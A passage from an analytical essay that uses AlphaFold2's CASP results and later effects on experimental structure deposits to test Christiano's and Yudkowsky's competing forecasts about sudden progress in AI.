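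The answer also depends on how the field is defined. Many groups worked on structure prediction, but only one well-funded industrial team was known to be attempting end-to-end prediction. If defenders of smooth progress can narrow the field after every jump until only the winner is left, no result could count against their theory. A fair definition is one that an observer could have chosen in 2018, and CASP itself is the obvious candidate. By that standard, AlphaFold2 is evidence against a simple rule that crowded fields don't make sudden jumps.

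Christiano's second exception fits better. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he allowed for "giant wins by a new competitor coming up at a faster rate of progress". He expected such a newcomer to appear first with something slightly worse than the existing best, which would give observers some warning. DeepMind's first entry, in 2018, already came first, but its total was only 12% above the runner-up's. Observers could therefore see a new competitor improving unusually fast two years before it pulled far ahead.

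Christiano also expected the usefulness of AI products to grow smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". He was talking about programming tools, but CASP's timetable similarly affected the size of the steps seen in protein structure prediction. Progress inside DeepMind could have been smooth, as Christiano would expect, and still have reached everyone else as a jump.

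### Did the predictions become good enough to use?

How accurate a predicted structure must be to be useful depends on the job. Crystallographers, for example, can use one to interpret their data. An X-ray experiment records the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases, meaning how the waves line up with one another, and calculating a structure requires both. In molecular replacement, crystallographers estimate the missing phases from an approximate model of the protein. This works only if the model is close enough to the true structure, so a small gain in accuracy can turn a failure into a success.

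Before AlphaFold2, the approximate model usually came from a solved relative, and proteins without a close one were much harder to solve. Pereira and colleagues found that AlphaFold2's models worked in 30 of 32 cases from CASP14, which is strong evidence that its predictions were accurate enough for this purpose. It is less certain that AlphaFold2 was the first system to reach that level, because the team didn't run the same procedure on rival models. Some of those would probably have worked, since another group came within 15% of AlphaFold2's score on about 40% of the difficult targets.

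Yudkowsky mentioned the more demanding job of replacing experiments altogether. Mohnen and Gans tested how experimental work changed after DeepMind released AlphaFold2 to the public. They followed 530,495 proteins and measured how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. They then compared the change in experimental structures added to the public archive between proteins that AlphaFold2 covers well and those it covers poorly. The comparison allows proteins with different histories to follow different trends after the release.

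For a fully covered protein, total deposits rose by 41%. Follow-up deposits, on proteins that already had an experimental structure, rose by 64%. First structures did not increase, and the newly solved proteins tended to be closer relatives of proteins already in the archive.

AlphaFold2 therefore did not generally replace experiments. Mohnen and Gans's explanation is that a good prediction makes determining a protein's basic shape less valuable but makes further experiments cheaper. Researchers deposited more structures of proteins in alternative shapes or bound to other molecules, which AlphaFold2 could not supply, while structures with entirely new folds became less common.

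The 41% is a relative figure, so it may overstate the growth in total activity. If well-covered and poorly covered proteins each received 100 deposits a year, and researchers switched ten deposits from the poorly covered group to the well-covered one, the counts would become 110 and 90. That is a relative rise of 22% with no change in the total. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shift toward well-covered proteins than for a large overall increase.

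The last item on CASP's list of bursts was "No crystallography", presumably referring to a future when nobody would need it. Mohnen and Gans found no statistically clear change in X-ray deposits, while deposits from cryo-electron microscopy rose. Yudkowsky's word "replacing" fits only the narrower task of getting a first model of a protein. For that task the change was very large, because fewer than 5% of the proteins in the study had any experimental structure before AlphaFold2, and by 2022 AlphaFold2's public database held more than 200 million predictions.

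These findings also make Christiano's guess about AlphaFold2's value look too low, though they don't measure that value in money. He said he would be surprised if a research project produced something worth much more than it cost. AlphaFold2's main effect was to change which experiments people did, which is much harder to price than replacing experiments. If it had replaced 1,000 experiments at $100,000 each, it would have saved $100 million.

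### How much one case can show

AlphaFold2 shows that large jumps can happen even in a field with many competing groups, a public benchmark and decades of effort. It is much weaker evidence of how often they happen, since people discuss AlphaFold2 because its jump was large.

Suppose one person thinks that 25% of competitive research fields will see such a jump in a decade, and another thinks that 5% will. If they pick one field at random and find a jump, the evidence favours the first person by five to one. If they instead search 20 independent fields for at least one jump, the first person expects a 99.7% chance of finding one and the second expects a 64% chance, so finding one favours the first person by only about 1.6 to one.

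AI Impacts' collection of historical cases has a similar limitation, since its researchers searched for possible examples of discontinuous progress. Scott Alexander describes the problem in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky's preferred comparisons include AlphaFold, AlphaGo and nuclear weapons, while Christiano's include computers, ships and chess programs. Alexander warns that with so many comparisons to choose from, "you can get whatever result you want". A better test would be to choose the fields and measures before looking for jumps.

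Structure prediction also differs from the cases that matter most in the debate. It has a single well-defined answer for most proteins and a large public archive of examples to learn from, so a better method could show its full advantage at once. Christiano's central forecast concerns the growth of the world economy, which no single scientific tool is likely to affect much. One of Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting an abrupt change is that AI systems may improve their successors. People designed AlphaFold2, so its jump doesn't test that mechanism.
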